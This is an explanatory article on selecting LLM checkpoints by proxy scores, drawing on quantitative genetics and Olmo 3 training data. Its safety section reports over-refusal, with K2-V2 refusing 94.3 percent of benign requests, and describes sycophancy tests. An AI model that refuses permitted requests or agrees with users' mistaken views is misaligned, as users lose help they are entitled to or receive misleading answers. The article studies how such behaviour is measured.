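# Choosing intermediate checkpoints by proxy scores in multi-stage alignment training

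## Training stages, checkpoints and the terms borrowed from breeding

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train the model in stages, each with its own data and method. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at some point in training. At the end of a stage, developers often have several checkpoints to choose from, called *candidates*, and carry only one or two forward.

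Developers choose between candidates using what they can measure at the time, such as accuracy on a set of maths problems or the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. This measurement is a *proxy score* for the *final behaviour*, meaning how the model that descends from a candidate acts after all remaining stages, which nobody can observe yet. A high-scoring candidate often becomes a good final model, but it can also become a worse one than a lower-scoring candidate would have. Developers who have discarded the lower-scoring one never find out whether this happened.

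Animal and plant breeders face a very similar problem when they select on a trait they can measure to improve a result they can't. They have a well-developed theory of this problem, and much of it applies to choosing checkpoints.

### From raw text to an assistant

Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 billion or 32 billion weights. It is a convenient running example because its developers released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe six training stages in *Olmo 3*.

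In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Pretraining for the smaller Olmo 3 model used 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from scientific PDFs and code. *Mid-training* continues on 100 billion tokens with a high proportion of maths, code, question-and-answer pairs and worked examples of reasoning. A *long-context* stage then adds 50 or 100 billion tokens, including many long documents, so that the model can process about 65,000 tokens at once.

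After these stages, the developers test what the raw model knows and can work out, using 43 benchmark tasks in areas such as maths, code, science and reading comprehension. None of the tasks test refusal, which is unsurprising because a base model is not yet an assistant. Scores can fall in later stages. The larger model's maths average rose from 48 to 70 in mid-training, then fell to 61 in the long-context stage.

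*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the base model on example answers, about 2.3 million for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it replies. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The Olmo team built its 200,000 pairs by having a strong model write the preferred answer and a very weak model write the rejected one. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, here to about 105,000 prompts, and receives a grade for each. A program compares maths answers with a reference and runs code against test cases, while a second language model rates chat replies. The algorithm is a variant of GRPO, which scores each sampled answer against others to the same prompt. After each stage, the team ran the same suite of tests covering maths, reasoning,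 code, instruction following, knowledge, chat and safety.

The order of stages is a convention that not every model follows. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes what models do with the information they represent, follows several open model families stage by stage. Apertus 1.5 goes through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, in that order. One branch of Olmo 3 skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. A score taken after reinforcement learning is the last one in Olmo 3 Think, but in Apertus 1.5 it must still hold after two more stages.

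### Where candidates come from, and why nobody finishes them all

Many of the choices are about data. The Olmo team made five successive data mixtures for mid-training and trained a model on each. They scored each model, gave it a quick round of SFT, and scored it again. From the first mixture to the third, the base-model average rose by 1.0 point and the average after SFT rose by 0.1. From the third to the fifth, the two averages rose by 2.4 and 2.0 points respectively.

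Developers can also produce candidates by changing the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the data. Two mid-training runs of the larger model with different seeds averaged 66.8 and 65.4 on maths. Changing the hyperparameters, the settings of the training procedure, produces more candidates. The team tried four learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment to the weights, for SFT, and varied both the learning rate and the amount of data for DPO. Each run also produces checkpoints at successive steps, and a developer could keep any of them.

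Training all of these to the end would cost too much. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-weight Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Pretraining and the other base stages used 47 of those days. Post-training was shorter, but keeping several candidates at each stage multiplies the number of runs. The reinforcement learning alone took about five days, so four SFT candidates with four DPO candidates each would require sixteen reinforcement learning runs, or eighty days one after another on the same hardware. Evaluation also took 10 to 20 percent of the computing budget while the team developed its recipe on the smaller model.

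So developers narrow down the candidates early. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often choose data mixtures using pretraining benchmarks alone, assuming that the ranking will survive fine-tuning. To test this, the researchers trained models on nine mixtures and compared accuracy before and after SFT. The correlation, averaged over benchmarks, was 0.49 for models with 240 million weights and 0.59 for models with a billion. The early score is therefore useful, but not reliable enough to choose between mixtures with similar scores.

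At the SFT and DPO stages, the Olmo team judged the leading candidates by their benchmark averages and by their answers to a series of informal questions, which it calls "vibe tests". For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without lengthy reasoning, the team took two DPO candidates into reinforcement learning, the one with the best average and one that scored slightly lower but did better on the vibe tests.

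Models trained on preference data that discouraged long answers scored lower on benchmarks at the DPO stage than models trained without that control, but ended higher after reinforcement learning. This is a *rank inversion*, in which candidates that score higher at one stage end lower after the next. A developer who kept only the top scorer at the DPO stage would have discarded the model that ended higher. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that, at least for the smaller model, the inversion arose because reinforcement learning capped each answer at about 8,000 tokens, a limit that a terse model can use better.

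### Selection is not training

Training changes a model, while selection picks among models that already exist and leaves them unchanged. The two are easy to confuse because developers alternate between them and may use the same measurement for both, but they fail in different ways.

Training on a score pushes the weights towards whatever raises that score, including behaviour that no earlier checkpoint showed. When the Olmo team ran reinforcement learning on instruction-following tasks alone, scores for following instructions went up while scores for chat went down. This was a fault in training, and mixing in other kinds of task repaired it. Selection can only choose among existing checkpoints, so if every candidate flatters the user, the winner will too. It may also choose the wrong candidate, as it would have done with the terse models. The score at that stage ranked those checkpoints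 in the wrong order for the purpose, although neither kind was faulty.

### What counts as final behaviour

Final behaviour includes the model's abilities, but for alignment it matters more whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether it also refuses harmless ones (*over-refusal*), whether it tells users what they want to hear (*sycophancy*), and whether it is honest.

Refusal is the easiest of these to score. HarmBench, one of the tests in the Olmo 3 suite, has 320 harmful prompts, and a separate model classifies each reply as safe or unsafe. XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts. WildJailbreak puts both harmful and benign requests in the elaborate framing that people use to get around a model's safeguards.

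An average over such tests can mislead badly. K2-V2, a model with 70 billion weights from the LLM360 project, had the highest safety average, 88.5, among the models that Ettinger and colleagues compared with Olmo 3 Think 32B. It refused 99.6 percent of the harmful WildJailbreak requests, but also 94.3 percent of the benign ones, which are harmless requests with a suspicious framing. The benign requests count for only a twelfth of the average, so near-perfect scores elsewhere outweighed these refusals, and anyone selecting on the average would favor K2-V2.

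Sycophancy and honesty require more elaborate tests. Testers commonly ask a question twice, once plainly and once with the user's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the model changes its answer to agree. For honesty, one approach compares what a model asserts under pressure to mislead with what it answers without that pressure. The Olmo 3 safety suite tests neither, so its developers could have selected checkpoints for refusal at every stage without learning anything about sycophancy.

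A model released as final can later become an intermediate checkpoint. After releasing Olmo 3 Think 32B, the team continued the same reinforcement learning run from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The safety average rose from 68.8 to 83.6, while the chat score dropped by five points.

### The correspondence with breeding

Breeders distinguish the trait as they measure it in an animal from the animal's *breeding value*, the part that it passes on to its offspring. They can see only the first. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives the standard prediction for selection on a single trait over one generation, known as the breeder's equation:

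*R* = *h*²*S*

Here *S* is the mean of the chosen parents minus the mean of the whole population. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the trait's variance that comes from differences in breeding value. The response, *R*, is the offspring's mean minus the old population mean. With a heritability of 0.3, parents that average ten kilograms above the population mean have offspring that average about three kilograms above it. The other seven kilograms of the parents' advantage came from feed, weather, luck, or combinations of genes that mating breaks up.

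To compare how severe selection is across traits, breeders divide *S* by the trait's standard deviation and call the result the *selection intensity*, *i*. For a normally distributed trait, keeping the top quarter gives an intensity of 1.27, and keeping the top twentieth gives 2.06.

The terms translate as follows.

| In breeding | In choosing checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Animal or plant | Candidate |
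| Measured trait | Proxy score |
| Genetic value | Lasting difference between candidates in what the score measures |
| Environment | Random seeds and other chance effects |
| Heritability | Repeatability: the share of variance in a score that reflects lasting differences and not noise |
| Trait the breeder wants but cannot yet measure | Final behaviour |

Whether a seed counts as part of the environment can depend on what the developer is choosing. The seed used to sample a model's answers during a test affects only the score, so it is always noise. The seed of a training run changes the model's weights. If the developer will carry that checkpoint forward, the change is a real difference that the next stage inherits. If the developer is choosing a data mixture and will train a new, larger model on the winning mixture, the seed's effect is lost with the trial model, just as cattle do not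 pass the effect of a good summer on to their calves.

A developer choosing a checkpoint is more like a forester choosing seedlings to plant out than a cattle breeder. The seedling itself becomes the tree, whereas the breeder selects parents and looks for the result in their calves. A seedling's height after a few years is easy to measure, but the forester earns money from the timber it yields decades later, and growing every seedling to full size to compare them would be too expensive. Early height and final timber are best treated as related but distinct traits, because some seedlings grow quickly at first and then stall. The change in one trait that comes from selecting on another is called the *correlated response*, and it depends on how closely the two traits are correlated once noise is removed.

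### Where the correspondence fails

Checkpoints do not mate. A candidate hands on all of its weights to the next stage, with no reshuffling, which is why the counterpart of heritability is repeatability, a quantity that breeders use for repeated measurements of the same animal. The nearest thing to a cross is *merging*, in which developers average the weights of two models. It doesn't follow the breeder's arithmetic. In the simplest genetic model the expected offspring has the average of its parents' breeding values. The two mid-training runs that scored 66.8 and 65.4 on maths would then give 66.1, but the merged model scored 69.7, above both. (Early trials of merging on the smaller Olmo 3 showed no similar gain, so this is no law either.)

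The checkpoints of one run are not independent either. Fifty checkpoints from the last stretch of a run are closer to fifty measurements of one model than to fifty different models. The Olmo team used this to find out how noisy each benchmark was. It scored the final 50 checkpoints of an earlier model's training run and compared the scatter in their scores with the differences between ten separately trained models. A developer who picks the best of those fifty is selecting mostly on noise, even if the calculated selection intensity is high. Checkpoints from the middle of pretraining have another problem, because their scores depend heavily on the learning rate at that moment. To follow the progress of its larger model, the team averaged the weights of four checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, before testing.

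The biggest difference is that developers design the next stage of training and can change it, while a forester can choose the site but not the next forty years of weather. Developers even fit that stage to the candidate checkpoint. Before reinforcement learning on the smaller Think model, the Olmo team had the starting checkpoint attempt each problem eight times and removed those it solved more than 62.5 percent of the time, so a different checkpoint would have been trained on a different set of problems. The cap on answer length was also a setting. If the conjecture about terse models is right, a higher cap might have shrunk or reversed their advantage, and a correlation between early score and final behaviour measured under one cap might not hold under another.

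## How selecting on one trait changes another

*Univariate and Multivariate Selection* (Walsh, 2016) reports a 25-generation experiment on fruit flies. The experimenters bred one line from the quarter of flies with the most abdominal bristles and another from the quarter with the fewest. The lines ended with averages of 33.4 and 2.4 abdominal bristles. Nobody had selected for bristles on the sides of the thorax, but their averages changed too, to 26.4 in the first line and 12.8 in the second.

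This is a correlated response, and its expected size follows from the breeder's equation in a few lines of algebra.

### The derivation

A developer scores many candidates on a proxy and keeps the best. The standard deviation is σₘ for the measured proxy scores, σₚ for the true proxy values (with noise removed), and σ for the true final values. The repeatability of the proxy score is *h*².

1. The selected candidates lead the average by *S* = *i*σₘ on the measured score, by the definition of selection intensity.
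2. Part of that lead is luck. By the breeder's equation, the real part is *h*²*S* = *ih*²σₘ. Repeatability is the true variance divided by the measured variance, so *h* = σₚ/σₘ, and the real lead can also be written *ih*σₚ.
3. Now regress the true final value on the true proxy value. The slope of the best straight line is ρσ/σₚ, where ρ is the underlying correlation.
4. Multiply the real lead by the slope. The σₚ cancels.

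Gain in final value = *i* × *h* × ρ × σ

Suppose that the measured refusal scores of SFT checkpoints have a standard deviation of 4 points and a repeatability of 0.64. The top 5% (*i* = 2.06) score 8.2 points above average on the test, but their true scores are 5.3 points above average. If true scores have a correlation of 0.5 with final refusal, and final refusal has a standard deviation of 5 points, then final refusal rises 0.78 points per point of true score. The selected checkpoints therefore end 4.1 points above average in final refusal, about half their measured lead.

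The derivation assumes that the noise in the proxy score is unrelated to the final value. It also needs the underlying correlation, which can differ from the observed one even in sign. In one of Walsh's exercises, two traits have an observed correlation of −0.5 and a genetic correlation of +0.5. Parents chosen for being 10 units above average on the second trait are about 5 units below average on the first. Their offspring are 3 units above average on the first trait, because the parents' low values came from their environment, which they do not pass on. Something similar could happen with two checkpoint scores taken from the same batch of sampled answers. If the batch happens to contain long answers, one score may rise and the other fall without any lasting difference in the checkpoint.

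### What each factor contributes

Selection intensity depends on how many candidates there are and how many the developer keeps. Breeders usually keep a percentage of a large population, but a developer often keeps one checkpoint out of a handful. For normally distributed scores, the expected lead of the best candidate is as follows.

| Number of candidates | Selection intensity, keeping the best one |
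|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Keeping the top tenth of a very large population gives 1.75, a little more than the best of ten. Returns diminish quickly. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.97, and the next 900 add only 0.73.

The product *h*ρ is the correlation between the measured proxy and the true final value, and breeders call it the *accuracy* of selection. A noisy score (low *h*) and a weak underlying correlation (low ρ) reduce it in the same proportion. Repeated testing raises *h* but doesn't change ρ, which depends on what the proxy measures and on what the remaining training does.

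If the candidates would all end up behaving alike, because they hardly differ or because later training erases their differences, then the last factor, σ, is close to zero and even choosing well among them gains almost nothing. Breeders can do little to raise σ except bring in new stock. Developers have more freedom, since they can make the training data differ more from one candidate to the next.

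### Parents, clones and seedlings

For a breeder, σ is the spread of breeding values, and the gain appears in the offspring, with both parents contributing to it. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* describes a plant breeder who picks the best mother plants after pollination. The pollen came from unselected fathers, so the response is half what selection on both sexes would have given.

Clones pass on their entire genome, including gene combinations that mating would break up. Their response to selection therefore depends on *broad-sense* heritability, which counts all genetic differences and is never smaller than narrow-sense heritability, the kind used for sexual populations. A single round of selection gains at least as much among clones as in a sexual population with the same variances. Later rounds gain far less because selection soon uses up the differences among clones and only mutation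 replaces them.

When a checkpoint goes on to the next stage, the formula has no factor of one half, and *h*² includes every lasting difference between the candidates. The same is true for a clone or a planted-out seedling.

### When the proxy is the better thing to select on

It sounds obvious that selecting on the final trait itself must beat selecting on a proxy. It needn't. Dividing one predicted gain by the other gives

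indirect gain ÷ direct gain = (*i* × *h* for the proxy × ρ) ÷ (*i* × *h* for the final trait)

The spread σ cancels. Indirect selection works better than direct selection when the proxy's greater repeatability, or the more intense selection it allows, more than makes up for a correlation below 1.

In Walsh's example, the growth rate of pine seedlings has a heritability of 0.5 in a greenhouse, where conditions are uniform, and 0.2 in the field. A forester wants fast growth in the field. If the genetic correlation between growth in the two settings is 0.8, selecting in the greenhouse improves field growth 1.26 times as much as selecting in the field does. If the correlation is 0.5, it improves field growth only 0.79 times as much. The two methods produce equal improvement at a correlation of 0.63.

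Those figures assume equal selection intensity. If the forester could test either ten seedlings in the field or fifty in the greenhouse, selecting in the greenhouse would produce about 15 percent more gain, even at a correlation of 0.5.

Direct selection means training several candidates to the end and keeping the one that behaves best. Suppose the budget allows either four finished models or early scores for a hundred candidates, and both measurements are equally repeatable. The selection intensities are 1.03 and 2.51 respectively, so selecting on the early score is better whenever its underlying correlation with final behaviour exceeds 0.41. This result holds only if the hundred candidates really differ, so neighbouring checkpoints from one run would not be enough.

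### Gain per year

Breeders also divide the gain from each round of selection by the *generation interval*, the average age of the parents when their offspring are born. A less accurate selection method can therefore produce more gain per year if it is faster.

Suppose a forester can select trees at age 8 or at age 30, breeding the next generation takes five more years either way, and height at 8 has a correlation of 0.6 with height at 30. With equal selection intensity and heritability, selecting at 8 produces 60 percent as much gain in height at 30, but takes 13 years instead of 35. Early selection therefore produces 1.6 times as much gain per year, and it would remain faster as long as the correlation was above 0.37.

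*Short-term Changes in the Mean* works through the same trade-off for *progeny testing*, in which a breeder judges a male by his offspring. At a heritability of 0.25, the average of more than five offspring predicts a male's breeding value better than his own measurement does. But in the chapter's example, waiting for the offspring raises the fathers' generation interval from 1.5 years to 2.5, so the test needs more than twelve offspring per male to give the faster yearly gain. With only two offspring per male, judging males on their own measurements gives almost twice the gain per year.

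*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* describes a commercial trial in laying hens in which the company Hendrix Genetics compared conventional selection with selection on DNA markers. Selecting on markers gave 21 to 62 percent more response, depending on the line. The larger advantage was that breeders could read the markers at hatching, which cut a generation from two years to about six months. Shorter generations also speed up inbreeding, and the article reports a concern from dairy breeding that they raise the risk of unwanted side effects.

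For a developer preparing a single release, unlike a forester who expects many cycles of selection, the total gain from a fixed computing budget matters more than the gain per year. Speed helps mainly by letting the developer consider more candidates.

### More candidates or a better proxy?

If the proxy has no measurement error (*h* = 1), the best of 100 candidates at a correlation of 0.3 gains 2.51 × 0.3, or about 0.75 standard deviations of the true final value. The best of 10 at a correlation of 0.5 gains 1.54 × 0.5, or about 0.77, so having ten times as many candidates does not quite make up for the weaker correlation. The best of 1,000 at 0.3 would gain 0.97, which the best of 10 would match at a correlation of 0.63.

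These are averages, but a developer usually keeps only one model. In either of the first two cases, the selected model still falls below the average candidate about one time in five.

Fan and colleagues compared nine data mixtures and found that scores before and after SFT had a correlation of 0.49 for the smaller models and 0.59 for the larger. These correlations are between measured scores, so they already include the noise, and multiplying them by the selection intensity gives roughly the expected gain in the later score, in standard deviations. The intensity for the best of nine is 1.49, so choosing the top mixture before SFT would gain about 0.73 standard deviations after it for the smaller models and 0.88 for the larger. Knowing the later scores in advance would gain 1.49, so choosing early gives up about half of the possible gain for the smaller models and two fifths for the larger.

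### When the correlation is negative

The algebra also holds when ρ is negative. At a correlation of −0.3, with the same error-free proxy, the candidate with the best proxy score out of 10 is expected to be 0.46 standard deviations below average on the other trait. That gap grows to 0.75 with 100 candidates and 0.97 with 1,000, whereas a candidate picked at random is expected to be average.

When the correlation is negative, everything that helps under a positive correlation does harm. Choosing from more candidates increases the loss in the other trait, and so does measuring the proxy more precisely, because noise makes the choice partly random and so weakens the selection. The loss doesn't show up in the proxy scores, since the selected candidates really are better at what the proxy measures.

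Breeders have seen this on a large scale, most clearly in hens, which peck and sometimes kill their cage mates. A hen that lays well in a crowded cage may do so partly at the others' expense, so selecting the best layers can make the whole flock worse.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, instead kept or rejected whole cages, each holding the offspring of one father. Yearly mortality fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth, with most of the improvement in survival by the third. Average survival rose from 169 days to 348, and eggs per hen housed from 91 to 237. The unselected control hens lived one to a cage, where mortality was 9.1 percent. This gives a benchmark for mortality without cage mates, but we can't use it to estimate how much of the fall in the group cages was due to other changes over the years.

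Individual selection had the opposite result. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports that hens bred by individual selection had lower annual production, extensive feather pecking and more deaths. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* reports that over more than 20 years of selection, egg production in the commercial Dekalb XL line rose significantly, while deaths from aggression and related injuries among hens with untrimmed beaks increased about tenfold.

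In *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014) give each bird two breeding values, one for its effect on its own trait and one for its effect on each cage mate's. Its total contribution is the first value plus the product of the second and the number of cage mates. When cage mates are unrelated and the two effects have a sufficiently negative covariance, selecting the individuals with the best trait values makes the trait worse in the population. This happened in flour beetles, where individual selection for larger populations produced smaller ones.

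In the quail experiment, Muir and colleagues housed the birds sixteen to a cage and estimated the quantities this theory uses. The variance was 24.6 for a bird's direct effect on its own weight and 1.04 for its effect on each cage mate, with a covariance of −1.2 between the two. These estimates imply a correlation of only about 0.09 between a quail's genes for its own growth and its total genetic contribution to growth in the cage. Individual selection should therefore achieve almost nothing, and birds in random groups gained only 0.13 grams per round of selection. When the experimenters housed relatives together, so that a bird's record also reflected its family's effect on cage mates, the gain was 1.30 grams.

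The mechanism in hens depends on cage mates, which checkpoints don't have, so it does not transfer. But the hens show that a trait can be the wrong one to select on even when it is heritable, easy to count and apparently what the breeder wants.

### Side effects of selecting for production

Selection for production has also harmed meat animals, but more slowly. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, reviewed more than 100 studies of broiler chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cattle. Selection had sped up growth as intended, and broilers reached a given weight about a day sooner each year. In one comparison, 9.7 percent of a commercial broiler strain from 1991 had died by 42 days, against 2.2 percent of a strain dating from 1957 that breeders had not selected for growth. A leg bone disorder affected 47.5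 percent of the modern birds and 1.2 percent of the older type.

The two strains came from different populations, so selection for growth may not explain the whole gap. Comparisons of selected turkeys with unselected control lines are better evidence. In a natural outbreak of erysipelas, a bacterial infection, 11.8 percent of turkeys selected for body weight died, compared with 1.6 percent of controls. When experimenters exposed birds to *Pasteurella* bacteria, 72.1 percent of the selected line and 43.6 percent of the controls died. When they used Newcastle disease virus, 32.5 percent of the selected line and 15.8 percent of the controls died.

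Selection for production can improve or worsen other traits. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites one study in which selection for juvenile weight reduced aggressive encounters among poultry, and another in which selection for egg production made hens more aggressive. Data on the specific traits are needed to tell whether their correlation is positive or negative.

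### Where the straight line fails

The derivation assumed that final value increases linearly with the proxy score. If the relationship is curved, the average score of the selected candidates is not enough to predict their average final value, because two groups with the same average score but different spreads can have different average final values.

A curved relationship between proxy and final value matters most at the top of the range, where selection picks candidates. Suppose that final value equals 0.5*x* − 0.15*x*², where *x* is the true proxy value in standard deviations from its mean. Final value rises up to *x* = 1.67 and falls beyond it. A straight line fitted to the whole population has a slope of 0.5 and would predict average gains of 0.77, 1.25 and 1.62 for the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates. The actual gains are 0.51, 0.43 and 0.18, so they shrink as the number of candidates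 grows, even though proxy and final value are positively correlated across the whole population.

Candidates with extreme scores may also get them for a different reason than ordinary candidates do. In one set of experiments that Rauw and colleagues review, researchers force-fed chicks from lines bred for high and for low body weight. On the first day of life, low-weight chicks could take in 150 percent more than they ate by choice, while high-weight chicks could not be overfed. Damaging the part of the brain that controls hunger made low-weight hens obese but had no such effect on high-weight hens. These results suggest that selection for high weight had already disabled their sense of fullness. Similarly, a checkpoint that refuses every harmful request may have learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones very well, or it may refuse nearly everything, as K2-V2 nearly did with suspiciously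 framed requests.

Selection also changes the correlations it relies on. Part of this change is simple arithmetic, and Dekkers gives the formulas in *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance*. If a developer keeps the top quarter of candidates on a proxy that has a correlation of 0.5 with the final value, the correlation among those candidates falls to 0.27, because their proxy scores differ much less. Selection can also create a correlation where there was none. If a developer keeps the top quarter on the sum of two unrelated and equally variable scores, the two scores will have a correlation of about −0.6 among the candidates kept, since a candidate that is weak on one must be strong on the other to be selected.

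Over many generations, selection changes the genes, which can change the correlation between two traits. Walsh imagines four genes that affect both traits: one raises both, one lowers both, and two raise one trait while lowering the other. Selecting for both traits soon fixes the favourable versions of the first two genes, so they no longer vary. The remaining variation comes from the genes with opposite effects, and the correlation drifts towards negative. A correlation measured before a long programme of selection may therefore be a poor guide to later rounds.

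### How well the predictions have held up

Le Rouzic, Renneville and colleagues (2020), in *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size*, conclude from artificial selection experiments that quantitative genetics convincingly predicts short-term responses in a single selected trait. Its predictions of correlated responses have been at least qualitatively right, but its predictions for selection on several traits at once have been inconsistent. There is therefore more reason to trust the theory on the direction of a correlated change than on its size.

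In the quail experiment, the observed responses did not differ significantly in size from the predicted ones. But in a companion experiment, which selected quail on an index of their direct and social effects, gains were smaller than predicted. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* attributes the shortfall mainly to errors in estimating the variances and covariances, and to changes that selection caused in them. Estimation errors are common because even large experiments estimate genetic correlations imprecisely. *Selection Response*, a textbook chapter on crop breeding by Beavis, Lamkey and Mahama, even claims that realized gains are always smaller than predicted ones.

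Le Rouzic and colleagues selected medaka, a small Japanese fish, for large or small size over six generations and kept records on 5,285 fish. Because immature fish could not breed, they were also selecting for early maturity. The large line grew about 6 percent longer than the control, with nearly all of the gain in the first two generations. The small line did not shrink, and the share of mature fish did not rise in any line. The researchers considered chance changes in gene frequencies, inbreeding, natural selection against small fish, and genetic correlations too weak to detect, but none of these could explain the result alone.

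## Measurement noise and the overrated best checkpoint

Running the same test twice on one checkpoint usually gives two different scores. This noise lowers *h* in the formula for the gain from selection, so choosing by the score gains less. It also makes the winning checkpoint look better than it is, because the highest score is usually due partly to luck.

### Where the noise comes from

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this *prediction noise* and distinguishes it from *data noise*, which arises because a test contains only a sample of the possible questions. Developers can measure prediction noise by having the model answer every question again, but this doesn't reveal data noise because the questions stay the same.

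Some of the data noise cancels when every candidate answers the same questions. An unusually hard set lowers all the scores but does not change the differences between them. The remaining noise comes from questions that happen to suit one candidate better than another. Prompt wording adds further variance, which *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates separately. A developer who always uses the same wording never sees this variance, but the scores can still favour a candidate that copes well with that wording.

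The training seed also affects which questions a model gets right. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy varied little between seeds, except in two runs at the largest size where the training loss had spiked. Individual answers varied much more. Models that differed only in their seed had an agreement score of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two checkpoints with the same total score can therefore get different questions right, and either could come out ahead on another sample of questions.

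Scores on tests of gender bias varied a lot between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are unreliable, because they have too few items or poor ones, and that the models' actual biases differ less than their scores do. A developer choosing a model by these scores alone could easily mistake their spread for an equally large difference in bias.

### Calculating repeatability

The repeatability of a score depends on the size of each of these sources of variance. If every candidate answers the same *n* questions *k* times each, then

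*h*² = *L* ÷ (*L* + *T* + *Q*/*n* + *A*/*nk*)

*L* is the variance of the lasting differences, and *T* is the variance due to the training seed. *Q* measures how much the candidates' relative performance varies between questions, and *A* measures how much a model's answer to the same question varies between tries. *T* matters only when choosing a recipe, such as a data mixture. If the next training stage starts from the checkpoint itself, the seed's effect is part of *L*.

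Suppose the candidates' true refusal rates average 80 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so *L* is 4. A single reply is either a refusal or not, so its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, or 1,600 in squared percentage points. Say 800 of this comes from some prompts being easier for every candidate to refuse, 200 from prompts that suit particular candidates (*Q*), and 600 from the random sampling of answers (*A*). If we ignore the training seed, the repeatability depends on the test as follows.

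| Test for each candidate | Noise variance | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, a different set for each candidate, one answer each | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| The same 400 prompts for all, one answer each | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| The same 400 prompts for all, four answers each | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| The same 1,600 prompts for all, one answer each | 0.5 | 0.89 |

Giving all candidates the same prompts halves the noise without extra compute. The last two tests both require 1,600 answers per candidate, but the one with more prompts is better because new prompts average out both *Q* and *A*, while repeated answers average out only *A*.

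More testing does not reduce *T*. The two Olmo 3 mid-training runs with different seeds differed by 1.4 points on maths, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1 point, though two runs give only a rough estimate. With a seed variance of 1 in the example above, repeatability could not exceed 0.8 even with unlimited prompts. To raise it further, the developer would have to train each recipe more than once.

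Adding items to a benchmark helps only if the items are good. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found subsets of existing benchmarks that distinguished real differences between models from noise better than the full sets did, sometimes with fewer than half the items.

### Averaging over checkpoints

Scores also fluctuate during training. Heineman and colleagues trained models with a billion weights and found that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, spanned a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints. They also trained ten such models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks that varied most between these models were largely the ones that varied most between the last checkpoints of a single run. A developer can therefore identify noisy benchmarks from a single run.

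The researchers then divided the spread of scores between models by the scatter between one model's last checkpoints. This signal-to-noise ratio is closely related to repeatability. For 25 pretraining data mixtures, they checked how often small models ranked two mixtures in the same order as models with a billion weights. The ratio explained 63 percent of the variation in this agreement between benchmarks, while neither the spread nor the scatter alone predicted it well. Averaging over several checkpoints raised the agreement by 2.4 percent.

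If *m* scores each have a repeatability of *h*² and their noise is independent, their average has a repeatability of *mh*² ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*h*²). Averaging four scores with a repeatability of 0.5 would give a repeatability of 0.8. Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints gives a lower repeatability than this, because the checkpoints answer the same questions and resemble each other. Averaging also only helps a developer choose between runs, not between neighbouring checkpoints.

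Which of two runs looks better can depend on the checkpoint. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested whether a short warm-up on artificial bracket sequences improves later pretraining. They compared models with and without the warm-up in 12 combinations of model size and data mixture, both at the last checkpoint and on average over the last six. On the average of ten general benchmarks, the same model was ahead by both measures in every combination. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the model that was ahead differed between the two measures in 6 of the 12. In one of these, the model with the warm-up scored 2.9 points higher at the last checkpoint but 0.3 points lower on average, and it was ahead at only two of the six checkpoints. The averages include the last checkpoint, so they are closer to its results than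 a separate measurement would be.

### Why the top score is too high

Noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so the score of a randomly picked candidate is right on average. But the top scorer is picked for its high score. Of two equally good candidates, the one with positive noise is more likely to win, so the winner's score is too high on average. This is the *winner's curse*, and it arises even if the test is fair to each candidate.

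The correction is the breeder's equation applied to one candidate:

expected true value = average + *h*² × (score − average)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls every score towards the average. The formula is exact when true values and noise are both normally distributed. With 20 candidates and a repeatability of 0.5, the best one scores 1.87 standard deviations above average, but its expected true value is only about 0.93 above, so half of its apparent lead is luck. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates. With 100, the best one scores 2.51 standard deviations above average, and its expected true value is about 1.25 above.

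In the refusal example, when each of 20 candidates is tested on its own 400 prompts, the winner has an expected score of 85.3 percent and a true refusal rate of 82.6 percent. When all 20 are tested on the same 1,600 prompts, the winner's expected score falls to 84.0 percent, but its true rate rises to 83.5 percent. A developer who judged the two tests by their winners' scores would therefore prefer the first, even though the second leads to a better checkpoint.

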